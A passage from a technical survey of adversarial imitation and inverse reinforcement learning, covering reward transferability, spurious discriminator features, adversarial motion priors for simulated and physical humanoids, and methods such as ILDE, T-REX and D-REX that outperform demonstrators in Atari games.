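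In a follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) treat the unknown matrix as random and show that the rank condition then holds with high probability when there are many states. They infer that AIRL's framework is sound and that poor transfer comes from noisy policy training.

However, the rank condition cannot be sufficient. In an environment with two rooms, one available action, and a coin toss that determines the next room, P − I has rank 1, as required. But an expert with only one action behaves the same under every reward, so the demonstrations are equally consistent with a preference for either room. In a new building where the learner can choose its room, a reward with the wrong preference would send it to the wrong one. The rank condition averages over the expert's actions, which does not show whether the expert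 ever had a choice. The two rooms are also linked, so the original recovery theorem would give a wrong answer here if it did not require deterministic transitions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, also describes AIRL's split as approximate when transitions are random.

Another weakness is that the random matrices allow any state to lead to any other, whereas a robot can reach only nearby positions in one step. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou extend the analysis to cases where some obstacles are known, but this is still far from a model of a walking body.

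### Demonstrations from several environments

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, when the reward can take any form, data from one environment determine it only up to shaping and up to changes on state-action pairs that the optimal policy never visits.

Recording the expert in several environments can remove much of this ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that chooses where to request the next demonstration. The paper's bound on the loss in a new environment has two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveal, so more demonstrations from the same environments cannot reduce it.

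The researchers tested this on random tasks with 20 states and five actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations and measured its worst loss over 1,000 environments not used in training. In one series of tests, the ten training environments differed from one another by about the same amount. In the other, some were near-duplicates and some were outliers. Losses are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

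| Method | Training environments | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning, most informative next | 10 | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward learning, each in turn | 10 | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learning | 1 | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | 1 | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME (one policy for all environments) | 10 | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With a single training environment, the inferred reward transferred slightly worse than a cloned policy, which counts against the usual argument that rewards carry over and copied actions do not. These rewards could depend on actions, so the test does not contradict the state-only theorem. GAIL's reward did worst, even though the researchers trained a new policy on it for each test environment. Much of the improvement with ten environments came from variety alone, since RIME, which learns a policy and no reusable reward,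 also did well when the environments were evenly varied. The methods that learn a reward did clearly better than RIME when the variation was uneven.

In a second test, on 100 small mazes, the learner often chose mazes with no solution for the expert to demonstrate. With every goal walled off, the expert moved at random, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than another. By choosing mazes this way, the learner did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. The method assumes a finite set of states, a reward that is linear in known features, and an expert whose degree of randomness is known, so it does not yet apply to robots.

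Results from 2026 on larger simulated bodies are encouraging when the goal stays fixed. According to *ConTraIRL* (2026), the earlier method TraIRL kept 96–98% of the expert's return on four locomotion tasks when only the transition rules changed. When the goal could change as well, TraIRL kept 50–57%, while ConTraIRL, which represents the goal and the transition rules separately, kept 93–97%.

### Features that have nothing to do with the task

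A discriminator can separate the expert's data from the learner's by any difference between them, such as the sliding feet in the converted human movements described earlier. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Zolna, Reed and colleagues (2019) studied robot manipulation from camera images and found that discriminators tend to associate irrelevant visual details with the expert. The resulting reward contained little information about the task, and the robots performed poorly.

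This can happen because AIRL's formula for f contains the term log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)), which vanishes only if the learner can visit the same states as the expert. Suppose that 99% of the expert's images are bright and only 1% of the learner's are, because someone recorded them on different days. Brightness then shifts f up or down by 4.6, whereas the two actions in the earlier example differ by 1. A perfect discriminator's output would still reflect the difference between the actions, but a trained network can classify 99% of the images correctly from brightness alone, so training does little to make it learn anything else. If the robot can also turn its camera towards a window, it may earn reward for doing so.

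As a remedy, Zolna and colleagues choose images that contain no task behaviour, such as the opening frames of each episode, and require the discriminator to do no better than chance on them. If lighting distinguishes the expert in those frames, the discriminator can no longer rely on it. Their method outperformed both GAIL and behaviour cloning. Defenders of reward learning can fairly reply that the inputs are at fault and that designers can restrict them, as Fu and colleagues did when they removed actions from g. Both approaches still require a person to decide what is irrelevant. Using the opening frames also does not help with differences that appear only later, such as the expert's characteristic speed.

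### Fitting the data and fitting the task

A reward can rely on relevant features, fit the demonstrations perfectly and still be wrong about the task. Zhou and Li, in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), therefore distinguish data alignment, which is fit to the demonstrations, from task alignment. They define a task by which policies count as acceptable. A reward is aligned with the task if every acceptable policy has a higher return under it than every unacceptable one. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning checks only data alignment.

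In *Does Latent Context Help?*, a study of Arctic shipping, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) show how far these can diverge. They learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers. They then froze each reward, trained a new policy on it, and measured how often that policy reached its destination on held-out voyages. A random policy succeeded 9% of the time.

When the researchers computed routes by planning, a simple linear reward produced the most realistic ones. But a policy trained on that reward by trial and error peaked at a success rate of 38.5%, then fell to 17.5% as it learned to loiter where the reward was high. Training on AIRL's state-only g gave the highest success rate, 81%. Training on GAIL's −log(1 − D) reached 62%, with wide variation between runs, so a discriminator that has not converged to 1/2 can still be somewhat useful as a reward. However,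 GAIL predicted the captains' next moves slightly better than this version of AIRL did, and behaviour cloning predicted them better than either.

The 81% is good evidence for AIRL's design, though it comes from three training runs. The transfer was also milder than in the disabled-ant test, because the ships, routes and policy were new but the map and the effects of actions were the same.

Zhou and Li address this problem with PAGAR, which keeps every reward fitting the demonstrations to within a set tolerance instead of committing to one. It looks for a policy with low regret under all of these rewards, where regret is the best possible return under a reward minus the policy's own. One network searches for the reward with the highest regret, a second policy estimates the best possible return, and the main policy trains to reduce its regret. Zhou and Li report better results than standard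 methods on complex tasks and in changed environments.

The car on the verge shows both the appeal and the limits of this approach. One reward that fits the recording neither adds nor subtracts anything for crossing the pavement, and another subtracts 10 for each crossing. Cutting across has a regret of 0 under the first reward and 8.09 under the second, while steering back has a regret of 0.16 under the first and 0 under the second. Steering back has a much smaller worst-case regret, so the learner stays off the pavement even though no one demonstrated a slide.

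But a third reward, which subtracts 10 for each attempt to steer back, fits the recording just as well, and under it steering back has a regret of about 10. Of the three fixed choices on the verge, keeping straight, and so never returning to the road, now has the lowest worst-case regret, at 3.91. Zhou and Li's guarantees don't cover such cases because they assume that some policy has low regret under every candidate reward. Zhou and Li suggest tuning the tolerance by trial.

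More informative demonstrations would help more than tuning here. If the recording included one slide and the expert steered back, the third reward would fit badly and drop out of the set. The first would fall short by only 0.16, so it would stay, and the learner would again steer back under either remaining reward.

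## Recorded movement combined with a task reward in adversarial motion priors

AIRL tries to recover a goal that nobody has written down. Animators and robot builders can often write the goal as a short formula, such as moving north at 4 metres per second, but have no formula for moving like a person. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses two rewards. The designer writes a task reward for what a simulated character should do, and a discriminator trained on clips of recorded movement supplies a style reward for how it should move. AMP stands for adversarial motion priors, where a "prior" is a score for how natural a movement looks, whatever the task.

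### Scoring movement without actions

GAIL's discriminator scores state-action pairs, but motion-capture clips contain no actions because they record an actor's poses, not the forces that produced them. AMP's discriminator therefore assigns a score D(s,s′) to each pair of successive states, which are a thirtieth of a second apart. No action the policy takes appears in the demonstrations, so the score depends on whether the clips contain a similar transition between states.

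The discriminator receives only the velocity of the pelvis, the rotation and velocity of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body. It does not receive the goal, so the same clips can serve many tasks. Without the velocity features, a character that was supposed to roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground.

### From score to reward

D is not a probability here. Training makes this least-squares loss as small as possible:

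E_M[(D(s,s′) − 1)²] + E_π[(D(s,s′) + 1)²]

M stands for the clips and π for the learner, so the discriminator is trained to output +1 for recorded transitions and −1 for the learner's. Peng and colleagues chose this loss to avoid the nearly flat reward that an overconfident discriminator gives. If a transition has frequency p in the clips and q in the learner's movement, the score that minimizes the loss is (p − q)/(p + q), which is 0 when p and q are equal.

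The program converts the score into a style reward between 0 and 1:

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25 (D − 1)²)

The style reward is 1 at D = 1, 0.75 at D = 0 and 0 at D = −1. It is never negative, so it has the same survival bias as GAIL's reward.

Like DAC, AMP uses a gradient penalty, which it applies to the recorded movements. Without this penalty, the score may keep rising just beyond those movements, and the learner follows it past the data and oscillates. In tests that removed one component at a time, this penalty mattered most. Without it, performance fluctuated widely and the finished movements had visible flaws.

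In every experiment with a goal, the learner's reward was 0.5 × r_task + 0.5 × r_style. For moving in a given direction, the task reward is

r_task = exp(−0.25 (v* − v)²)

where v* is the target speed and v is the character's speed in the target direction. The table applies this to a target of 4 metres per second, with invented speeds and discriminator scores.

| Movement | Speed | D | Style reward | Task reward | Combined |
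|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural walk | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.548 |
| Awkward hopping | 3.8 | −0.8 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.590 |
| Natural run | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The hopping scores slightly higher than the walk because it does better at the task, even though it looks less natural. If the style weight rises above about 0.53 and the task weight falls to match, the walk scores higher. A natural run scores higher than both at any weighting, but the learner has to discover it.

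When the task and style rewards are added, the character is rewarded for moving naturally even if it makes little progress. *FMP* (2026), which replaces the discriminator with a model trained in advance, offers the alternative of multiplying the task reward by a factor that rises with the style reward from a fixed floor to 1. With a floor of 0.2, the reward is 0.10 for the walk, 0.35 for the hopping and 0.99 for the run. The floor keeps some task reward available early in training, when nothing the learner does looks natural.

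### A target other than the expert's behaviour

With a task reward, the learner balances matching the expert's occupancy measure against earning task return. Zhang and colleagues, whose PDM method trains a second policy to supply the expert data, write the objective as the task return minus β × KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E). If episodes last one step, the best policy chooses each movement with a probability proportional to ρ_E × exp(r_task/β). Suppose the recordings are split 80–20 between two movements, and the rarer one earns 1 more in task reward. The best split is then about 60–40 at β = 1 and 35–65 at β = 0.5, so a learner that copied the recorded 80–20 split would score below the optimum.

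That formula still gives zero probability to a movement missing from the data. AMP is more permissive because its style reward cannot fall below 0. When the style and task rewards have equal weights, an unnatural transition reduces the total reward by at most 0.5 per step, and training will still favor it if enough task reward follows.

Adding a task reward also changes how success is judged. Zhang and colleagues note that the discriminator's scores for the learner and the expert can diverge instead of converging, because the learner leaves out some of the recorded motion. An imitation gap often can't be measured either, since the actors never performed the task. Peng and colleagues instead report the task return on a scale from 0, the minimum possible, to 1, the maximum.

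### Movements that no clip contained

In one task, a humanoid character had to hit a target that could be some distance away. Each clip showed a person walking or punching, but never both. The character learned to walk to the target and punch it, achieving a task return of 0.73.

The task reward makes up for the style reward the character loses while switching between the two skills. Suppose the change from walking to punching takes ten steps, during which the style reward is 0.2 instead of 0.75. With both rewards weighted at 0.5, this lowers the total reward by 2.75. Once the character has hit the target, the task reward is 1 at every remaining step, compared with at most 0.6 before. The weighted gain is at least 0.2 per step, so without discounting it makes up for the loss within 14 steps, or about half a second.

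When the researchers added clips of people getting up from the ground, the character learned to recover from falls and continue its task. If it fell forwards, it tucked into a roll to get up sooner, although no clip showed that roll. Peng and colleagues attribute the roll to generalisation from the recorded behaviours, but the task reward probably contributed too, because recovering faster leaves more time to earn it.

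A character can also combine skills at the same moment. When trained on separate clips of walking and waving, a character that had to do both reached a return of 0.89 on each goal. With only walking clips, its return for waving was 0.31. With only waving clips, it waved well but moved with a clumsy shuffle. Even with both sets of clips, some movements looked unnatural, particularly when the character had to raise its hand high.

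The clips also limit what the task reward can achieve. With 56 varied clips, a character told to move at between 1 and 5 metres per second walked at low speeds, jogged at about 2.5 and ran at about 4.5. Its task return was 0.90. With only walking clips, it never ran, even when the target speed required it, and its return was 0.46. Returns were lower on harder tasks, such as 0.27 for an obstacle course with gaps, steps and overhead bars.

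Peng and colleagues also compared AMP, without a task reward, with motion tracking, which rewards the character for matching a particular clip pose by pose. Tracking had the smaller average pose error on 18 of 20 movements. For walking, the errors were 1.8 centimetres for tracking and 3.0 for AMP. Tracking is therefore better for reproducing a single clip, but AMP doesn't require anyone to design an error measure or choose which clip the character should follow at each moment.

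### Mode collapse

On the front flip, AMP's average error was 42.5 centimetres. The character learned to shuffle forwards without falling instead of flipping. This resembles mode collapse, in which an adversarially trained learner reproduces only a narrow part of the data. *AMP* reports mode collapse with large, varied datasets, where a character may ignore recorded behaviours that would suit its task better. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022) describes mode collapse within a single movement, where the policy repeats only the part that earns a high reward.

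An accurate discriminator discourages the learner from collapsing onto one behavior. Suppose half the recorded transitions show walking and half show running, but the learner only walks. The discriminator would then score walking at (0.5 − 1)/(0.5 + 1) = −0.33, which gives a style reward of 0.56. Running would score 1 and earn the full reward. But the learner gets this reward only if it happens to produce something close to running, and the stumbling gaits in between may score badly or end in a fall.

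One remedy in the 2022 paper is to show the discriminator several successive transitions at once, which makes it harder for the learner to succeed by repeating the same few safe ones. The paper also uses a Wasserstein loss, which keeps guiding the learner when the discriminator is very accurate. According to *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), other methods label the clips by type of movement and give the label to both the policy and the discriminator. The learner may still copy only part of each type, but it can't drop a whole type. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) goes further by training separate walking and running policies for a humanoid robot, because joint training produced a fast walk with long strides instead of a run.

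Leaving out part of the data is not always a fault. If the task only requires walking, for example, a learner that never runs is doing what the designer wants.

### A humanoid that climbs over obstacles

Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour*, trained the Noetix E1, a humanoid robot with 23 joints, to cross obstacles between about 0.35 and 1.05 metres high. They had eight clips with a total length of about 77 seconds, of which less than ten seconds showed someone crossing an obstacle. Training had three stages, all in simulation:

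1. A tracking policy follows the human clips, which yields versions of the movements that the robot can physically perform.
2. The main policy learns from a task reward and a style reward. The discriminator has four outputs, one each for high, middle and low obstacles and one for flat ground, and the program uses the output that matches the terrain.
3. The weight of the style reward gradually falls by half, while a new reward encourages the robot to put its hands and knees on sound parts of the surface.

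The reference movements now come from a simulator, so joint torques are available and are included in the discriminator's input. The torques again give the discriminator some information about actions. The table shows success rates in simulation as percentages, with 2,048 episodes per condition.

| Method | Low | Middle | High | All three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 96.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
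| One prior for all terrain | 100 | 65.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Four outputs, without stage 3 | 100 | 85.6 | 79.7 | 83.6 |
| Full method | 100 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 96.3 |

The robot needed the recordings to find a way over the middle and high obstacles, since the task reward alone never produced one. But the human way of climbing did not fully suit the robot's proportions. On a platform one metre high with a top one metre square, the full method succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 58.9% when the style weight stayed at its original value. Halving the weight without the reward for hand and knee placement gave 46.2%, slightly below the 50.6% from before stage 3. Loosening the imitation evidently helped only in combination with that placement reward.

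On the physical robot, the policy crossed 29 of 30 single obstacles and completed four of five courses containing all three types of obstacle. It also crossed 13 of 15 obstacles whose heights were one to three centimetres outside the training ranges, which is a modest test of generalisation. In the one failure on a single obstacle, an arm lost its support. In the failed course, the robot suddenly changed direction and tried the cartwheel-like movement for middle obstacles on a low one.

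That movement was natural but wrong for the obstacle. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of motion priors, most of which score whether a movement is plausible but not whether it suits the current goal or surroundings. The paper proposes learning from the policy's own experience which movements fit which situations.

### Recovering from falls, and when to switch the prior off

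Zhang and colleagues tested PDM on the PM01, a humanoid about 1.5 metres tall. Their climbing clip showed a box 0.40 metres high, but the robot also climbed one of 0.56 metres, without cameras or any information about the height. When a leg failed to reach the top, the robot tried again. It had practised in simulation on boxes from 0.4 to 0.8 metres high, a range that includes the higher box.

For another skill, the task reward covered only an upright trunk and stable standing, and the single clip showed someone getting up from lying face down. After a mild push, the trained robot stepped to regain its balance, and after a hard one it fell and got up through a kneeling position. In simulation, an ordinary AMP learner with the same task reward got stuck bent over and propped up on its head. Zhang and colleagues suggest it may have been exploiting the task reward. They demonstrate the recoveries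 on hardware but give no success rates.

In *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to make the Unitree G1 humanoid walk, run and recover from falls, using just three clips. One discriminator scores recovery and the other scores walking and running. The body's tilt determines which one is used during training. The paper gives the threshold as about 37 degrees, but its formula implies about 66. The physical robot got up from its front and its back, then walked and ran, though here too the researchers give no trial counts.

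A prior can also target physical quantities instead of appearance. In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) train the discriminator on quantities such as momentum and contact forces, taken from computed reference movements. At an 80% survival rate, the robot withstood pushes 16.7% stronger than with AMP, and it recovered in 47.9% less time.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, argue that some movements are better learned without a motion prior. Their two-legged robot used one for walking, goose-stepping and climbing stairs, but not for running or jumping, because they expected it to restrict the robot. Estimated success rates ranged from 83% for jumping to 97% for goose-stepping. These figures do not test the argument, because the detailed comparison is between goose-stepping with a prior and jumping without one. Other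 results suggest that a motion prior is compatible with running. Peng and colleagues' character ran at about 4.5 metres per second with one, and Lu and colleagues' robot followed speed commands of up to 3 metres per second. Wu and colleagues mention that they had few suitable recordings of running and jumping, and this shortage may explain the difficulty better than the prior itself.

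## Scoring above the demonstrator in Atari games

A character with a motion prior can outperform its recordings because a designer specifies a task reward. Without one, a learner needs something else to outperform the demonstrator. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) rewarded novelty as well as imitation in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*. Their learners averaged 5.33 times the expert's score on six Atari games, although each demonstration covered only a tenth of one life.

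### Why exact matching caps the return

A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly earns the same expected return, and it makes the expert's mistakes as well.

Suppose a task has one state and two buttons, only one of which earns a point. The expert presses the scoring button 80% of the time and so averages 0.8 points per step. A learner that always pressed it would average 1, but its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the expert would be above 0. Because only the expert ever presses the other button, GAIL's discriminator would give that button a D of 1 and the scoring button a D of 0.44, and training would push the learner back towards sometimes pressing the button that earns nothing.

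Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) call this a performance ceiling in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner gets past it by also receiving the task's real reward, so their result doesn't show what imitation alone can do.

The cap applies to a learner that reaches the optimum of its objective. Training usually stops short of the optimum, and the resulting error sometimes lifts the learner's score above the demonstrator's, as it did for GAIL on the Humanoid.

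### An objective that pays for departures

Zhao and colleagues changed the objective so that copying the expert is no longer the best solution. Their method, Imitation Learning with Double Exploration (ILDE), looks for the policy π that minimises

max over r in R of [ J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) ] − λ × Int(π)

J(π, r) is the expected return of π under the reward r, π_E is the expert's policy, and R is a class of reward functions with values between −1 and 1. The first part is the learner's largest shortfall in expected return, relative to the expert, under any reward in R. Int(π) is a transition model's total error in predicting each next state during an episode. The model learns only from the demonstrations, so its errors tend to be larger where the learner does something the demonstrations don't show.

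If λ is zero, the expert's policy is optimal. If copying the expert gives a shortfall of 0 and a prediction error of 2, while a new way of playing gives 5 and 20, the new way is better under the objective once λ exceeds 5/18, or about 0.28. This is true whether it scores more or fewer points than the expert, because the objective does not include the true return.

The objective limits how far the learner's true return can differ from the expert's. The expert's policy has a shortfall of zero, so a policy that does better under the objective can have a shortfall of at most λ times its *extra* prediction error. In the example, with λ = 0.5, that is 0.5 × 18 = 9. Zhao and colleagues assume that R contains the negative of each of its rewards. If R also contains the true reward, the learner's true return can be at most 9 above or below the expert's, so novelty could lower the return as well as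 raise it. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that learners will end up above the expert, and their experiments test this.

### Three rewards and two kinds of novelty

In the practical version, the learner receives the sum of three rewards at each step:

- The imitation reward is −log(1 − D). The discriminator comes from variational adversarial imitation learning (VAIL), a variant of GAIL that limits how much information about its input the discriminator can use.
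- The curiosity reward is λ times the squared distance between the predicted next state and the actual one.
- The exploration bonus is log(1 + d), where d is the distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour in a batch of recent experience. A distance of 1 earns 0.69 and a distance of 10 earns 2.40.

The curiosity reward comes from an earlier method, GIRIL, described in *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model* (Yu, Lyu and Tsang, 2020). They trained GIRIL on recordings of a single game life. One half of its network infers the action from two successive states, and the other predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The network stays fixed after this training.

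Curiosity therefore measures model uncertainty about what actions do, given only the demonstrations. The model is fixed, so its error in predicting an action's result doesn't shrink, however often the learner repeats the action. Some of that error also comes from the game's randomness. The exploration bonus measures how sparsely the learner's recent experience covers the area around a state, so it shrinks as the learner keeps returning there. Neither quantity measures uncertainty about an action's true reward, which was the problem with the car and the pavement.

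None of the three rewards can be negative, so their sum has the same survival bias as GAIL, and that bias can raise the score in many Atari games.

### What the regret bound covers

Zhao and colleagues proved a guarantee for a theoretical version of the method. Its exploration bonus is larger where value estimates that fit the collected data could still disagree, a form of the optimism common in provable algorithms. Regret here means the total amount, over T episodes, by which the learner's loss exceeds that of the best policy for the objective. With high probability, and leaving out logarithmic factors, it is at most of the order of

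H^(8/3) × d^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + ε_E × T

H is the length of an episode, d measures how complex the value functions can be, and ε_E is the error in estimating the expert's return from the demonstrations. Dividing by T gives the average regret per episode. The first term then falls as the cube root of T grows, so a thousand times as many episodes make it ten times smaller. The second term stays at ε_E however many episodes the learner trains for.

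The bound guarantees progress towards the best policy for the modified objective, which may score above or below the expert. It also assumes demonstrations of whole episodes, whereas the Atari learners received fragments. Zhao and colleagues note that the analysis does not apply directly to the version they tested, which uses a different bonus and updates the policy differently.

### Six games and a tenth of one life

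The experts were PPO policies trained for 10 million steps on each game's real score. The researchers recorded each expert until it first lost a life and gave the learners 10% of that recording. This came to about 200 steps for Demon Attack and about 12 for Star Gunner. The learners then trained for 50 million steps without seeing the score. The table shows the average true return over ten training runs.

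| Game | Expert | Discriminator only (VAIL) | Curiosity only (GIRIL) | Without curiosity | Without bonus | Without discriminator | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,918 | 91 | 8,524 | 3,233 | 8,521 | 11,453 | 11,453 |
| Demon Attack | 8,820 | 979 | 72,381 | 143 | 78,513 | 60,931 | 64,498 |
| Battle Zone | 22,410 | 5,081 | 25,203 | 5,412 | 18,179 | 43,708 | 59,109 |
| Q*bert | 6,246 | 3,754 | 76,491 | 10,849 | 26,900 | 54,169 | 70,566 |
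| Krull | 6,520 | 7,937 | 20,935 | 857 | 16,715 | 27,495 | 23,716 |
| Star Gunner | 22,495 | 219 | 542 | 764 | 478 | 16,526 | 25,361 |
| Average multiple of expert | 1 | 0.37 | 4.87 | 0.64 | 3.50 | 4.71 | 5.33 |

The full method had a higher average score than the expert on all six games. However, the learners trained for five times as long as the experts had, with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the experts may have had plenty of room to improve.

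The results also vary widely between runs. On Q*bert, the full method averaged 70,566 with a standard deviation of 75,310. On Star Gunner, it averaged 25,361 with a standard deviation of 38,557, so its average could easily have fallen below the expert's 22,495. If the runs are independent and the experts' scores are exact, the overall figure of 5.33 has a standard error of about 0.7. The full method's lead of 0.62 over the version without the discriminator has a standard error of about 0.9, so that lead could be due to chance. The full method's lead over curiosity alone is no more certain. The drop to 0.64 without curiosity is far too large to be noise.

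Q*bert dominates the averages. Without it, the full method scores 4.14 times the expert's score, the version without the discriminator 3.96 times, and curiosity alone 3.40 times. Q*bert also explains why adding the discriminator's reward to curiosity seems to do harm in the table, lowering the average from 4.87 to 3.50. Without Q*bert, the two averages are almost equal.

Known bugs in Q*bert might explain the spread in ILDE's scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes two that an evolutionary algorithm exploited. In one, the player jumps off the platform, an enemy follows and dies, and the player collects points and can repeat the trick indefinitely. In the other, finishing the first level in a particular way makes the platforms blink, and the score rises rapidly while the game fails to advance to the next level. According to *Back to Basics* (2018), an evolved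 Q*bert player averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, and one network that exploited the blinking platforms still scored low in 22 of 30 games. An exploit that works only sometimes would produce a spread like ILDE's, but Zhao and colleagues don't describe how their learners played, so this is a guess.

### How much of the gain was imitation?

The version without the discriminator gets no reward for resembling the expert. It uses the demonstrations only to train the curiosity model. Because that model predicts demonstrated transitions best, the agent gets the least reward for repeating them. This version still reached 4.71 times the expert's score, so most of the gain came from seeking novelty.

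Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues found that the full method overtook the expert for good 23% sooner on average than curiosity alone, and the version without the discriminator did so 25% sooner. When they replaced half of the expert's actions in the Beam Rider demonstrations with random ones, the learner still averaged 10,735 points, compared with 11,453 for clean demonstrations. They see this as robustness, but it also suggests that the expert's choices mattered little to the score.

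The two kinds of novelty seem to complement each other. On Star Gunner, every version that lacked either curiosity or the bonus scored below 800, while the two versions with both averaged more than 16,000. But more curiosity was not always better. On Beam Rider, lowering λ from 20 to 2 raised the average score from 8,973 to 12,600.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a task aligned with seeking novelty, and that this alignment accounts for some of its success. They also tested it on four MuJoCo tasks, where novelty is less useful, and the gains over curiosity alone were small. Scores rose from 1,447 to 1,878 on Hopper and from −60 to −51 on Reacher, but stayed level on Walker2d, at 998 against 997. The results don't include an expert's score, so they don't show whether any learner beat its demonstrator.

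Earlier work had already found that curiosity-driven agents often raise their scores in Atari games. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports this across 48 games, with agents that had no access to the score, to demonstrations or to any signal that an episode had ended. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) suggests a reason for games that are hard to explore, which is that a high score requires visiting many different places. Survival bias is a poorer explanation, because the agents in the 2018 study could not tell when they had died. But according to *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), curiosity alone cannot clear the more complex GameBoy games, where agents often settle on a single interesting sequence, such as entering a new map.

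GIRIL's own results fit this reading. With one full life as the demonstration, it beat the expert on all six games tested, while GAIL scored below the expert on every one. GIRIL more than tripled the expert's score on Q*bert, but its lead on the other five games ranged from 0.2% to 35%. Its reward is lowest where the learner repeats what the player did, which is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' argument that the method extracts the player's intention from the recording. GIRIL also kept a simulated pendulum balanced almost perfectly, but survival bias alone might produce that result.

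The ablations by Zhao and colleagues do not include a curiosity model trained on random play instead of the expert's. If scores stayed high with such a model, the demonstrations would have contributed almost nothing.

### Extrapolating from ranked demonstrations

Rankings give a learner evidence about which changes in behavior are improvements. Suppose the button-presser makes a second recording, pressing the right button only 60% of the time instead of 80%, and someone ranks it below the first. Over ten steps, a reward that agrees with the ranking must give a higher total for eight right presses and two wrong ones than for six right and four wrong. The right button must therefore earn more than the wrong one. The best policy under any such reward always presses the right button, though neither recording shows this.

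Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built this idea into a method named T-REX. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and the program adds up these rewards over each recording. If two recordings have totals A and B, the model's probability that the first is better is

exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B))

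With totals of 3 and 2, this probability is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the given rankings as probable as possible. It uses short clips from the recordings to get more comparisons. The program then keeps the reward fixed and trains a new policy on it. A reward of zero everywhere, which standard inverse reinforcement learning cannot rule out, gives every comparison a probability of 50% and so fits the rankings badly.

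A follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), removes the need for people to rank the recordings. Its method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator's behavior and then runs the clone with increasing amounts of random action. It ranks episodes with less randomness higher, on the assumption that randomness makes play worse.

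The table compares the learners with their best demonstrations. Both papers used weak demonstrators and report the best of three training runs, which makes the learners look better.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Best demonstration | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
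| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven of eight games and D-REX on six of seven. On Q*bert, T-REX's learned reward predicted scores poorly, but its policy found a repeatable way to lure an enemy over the edge, which no demonstration showed. D-REX exploited a known loophole in the same game. Excluding Q*bert, D-REX's average gain over the best demonstration was 39%, including its heavy loss on Pong.

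D-REX's evidence is stronger than ILDE's in one respect. Brown, Goo and Niekum also trained an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step it survived, and D-REX did better than this agent on every game except Pong. D-REX's reward must therefore contain more than a bonus for staying alive.

They also derived a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator. For a learned reward that is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, the condition is

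J(best) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible true return. On the right, ε is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and ε_Φ measures how much the learner's discounted feature totals differ from those of the best policy. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 2. A demonstrator must fall short by more than that before the guarantee applies, so weak demonstrators are easier to beat. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and checking it requires knowing the true reward.

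Rewards learned from rankings can also be wrong. On Pong, T-REX's reward favoured long games without a clear winner. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) identifies three tasks where a reward learned from preferences looks close to the true one on the training data but leads to bad behaviour when a policy optimises it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives a one-step problem and a finite dataset for which every reward that best fits T-REX's objective is wrong by a fixed margin. D-REX uses the same objective, so the example applies to it too.

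Another approach needs no rankings, but it requires knowing which features count as costs. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025), the learner is trained to beat each demonstration on every cost at once. For a lunar lander, this could mean touching down closer to the target and rotating less. A learner that succeeds is at least as good as the demonstrations under any reward that penalises only those costs.

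### Finding the best behaviour in mixed data

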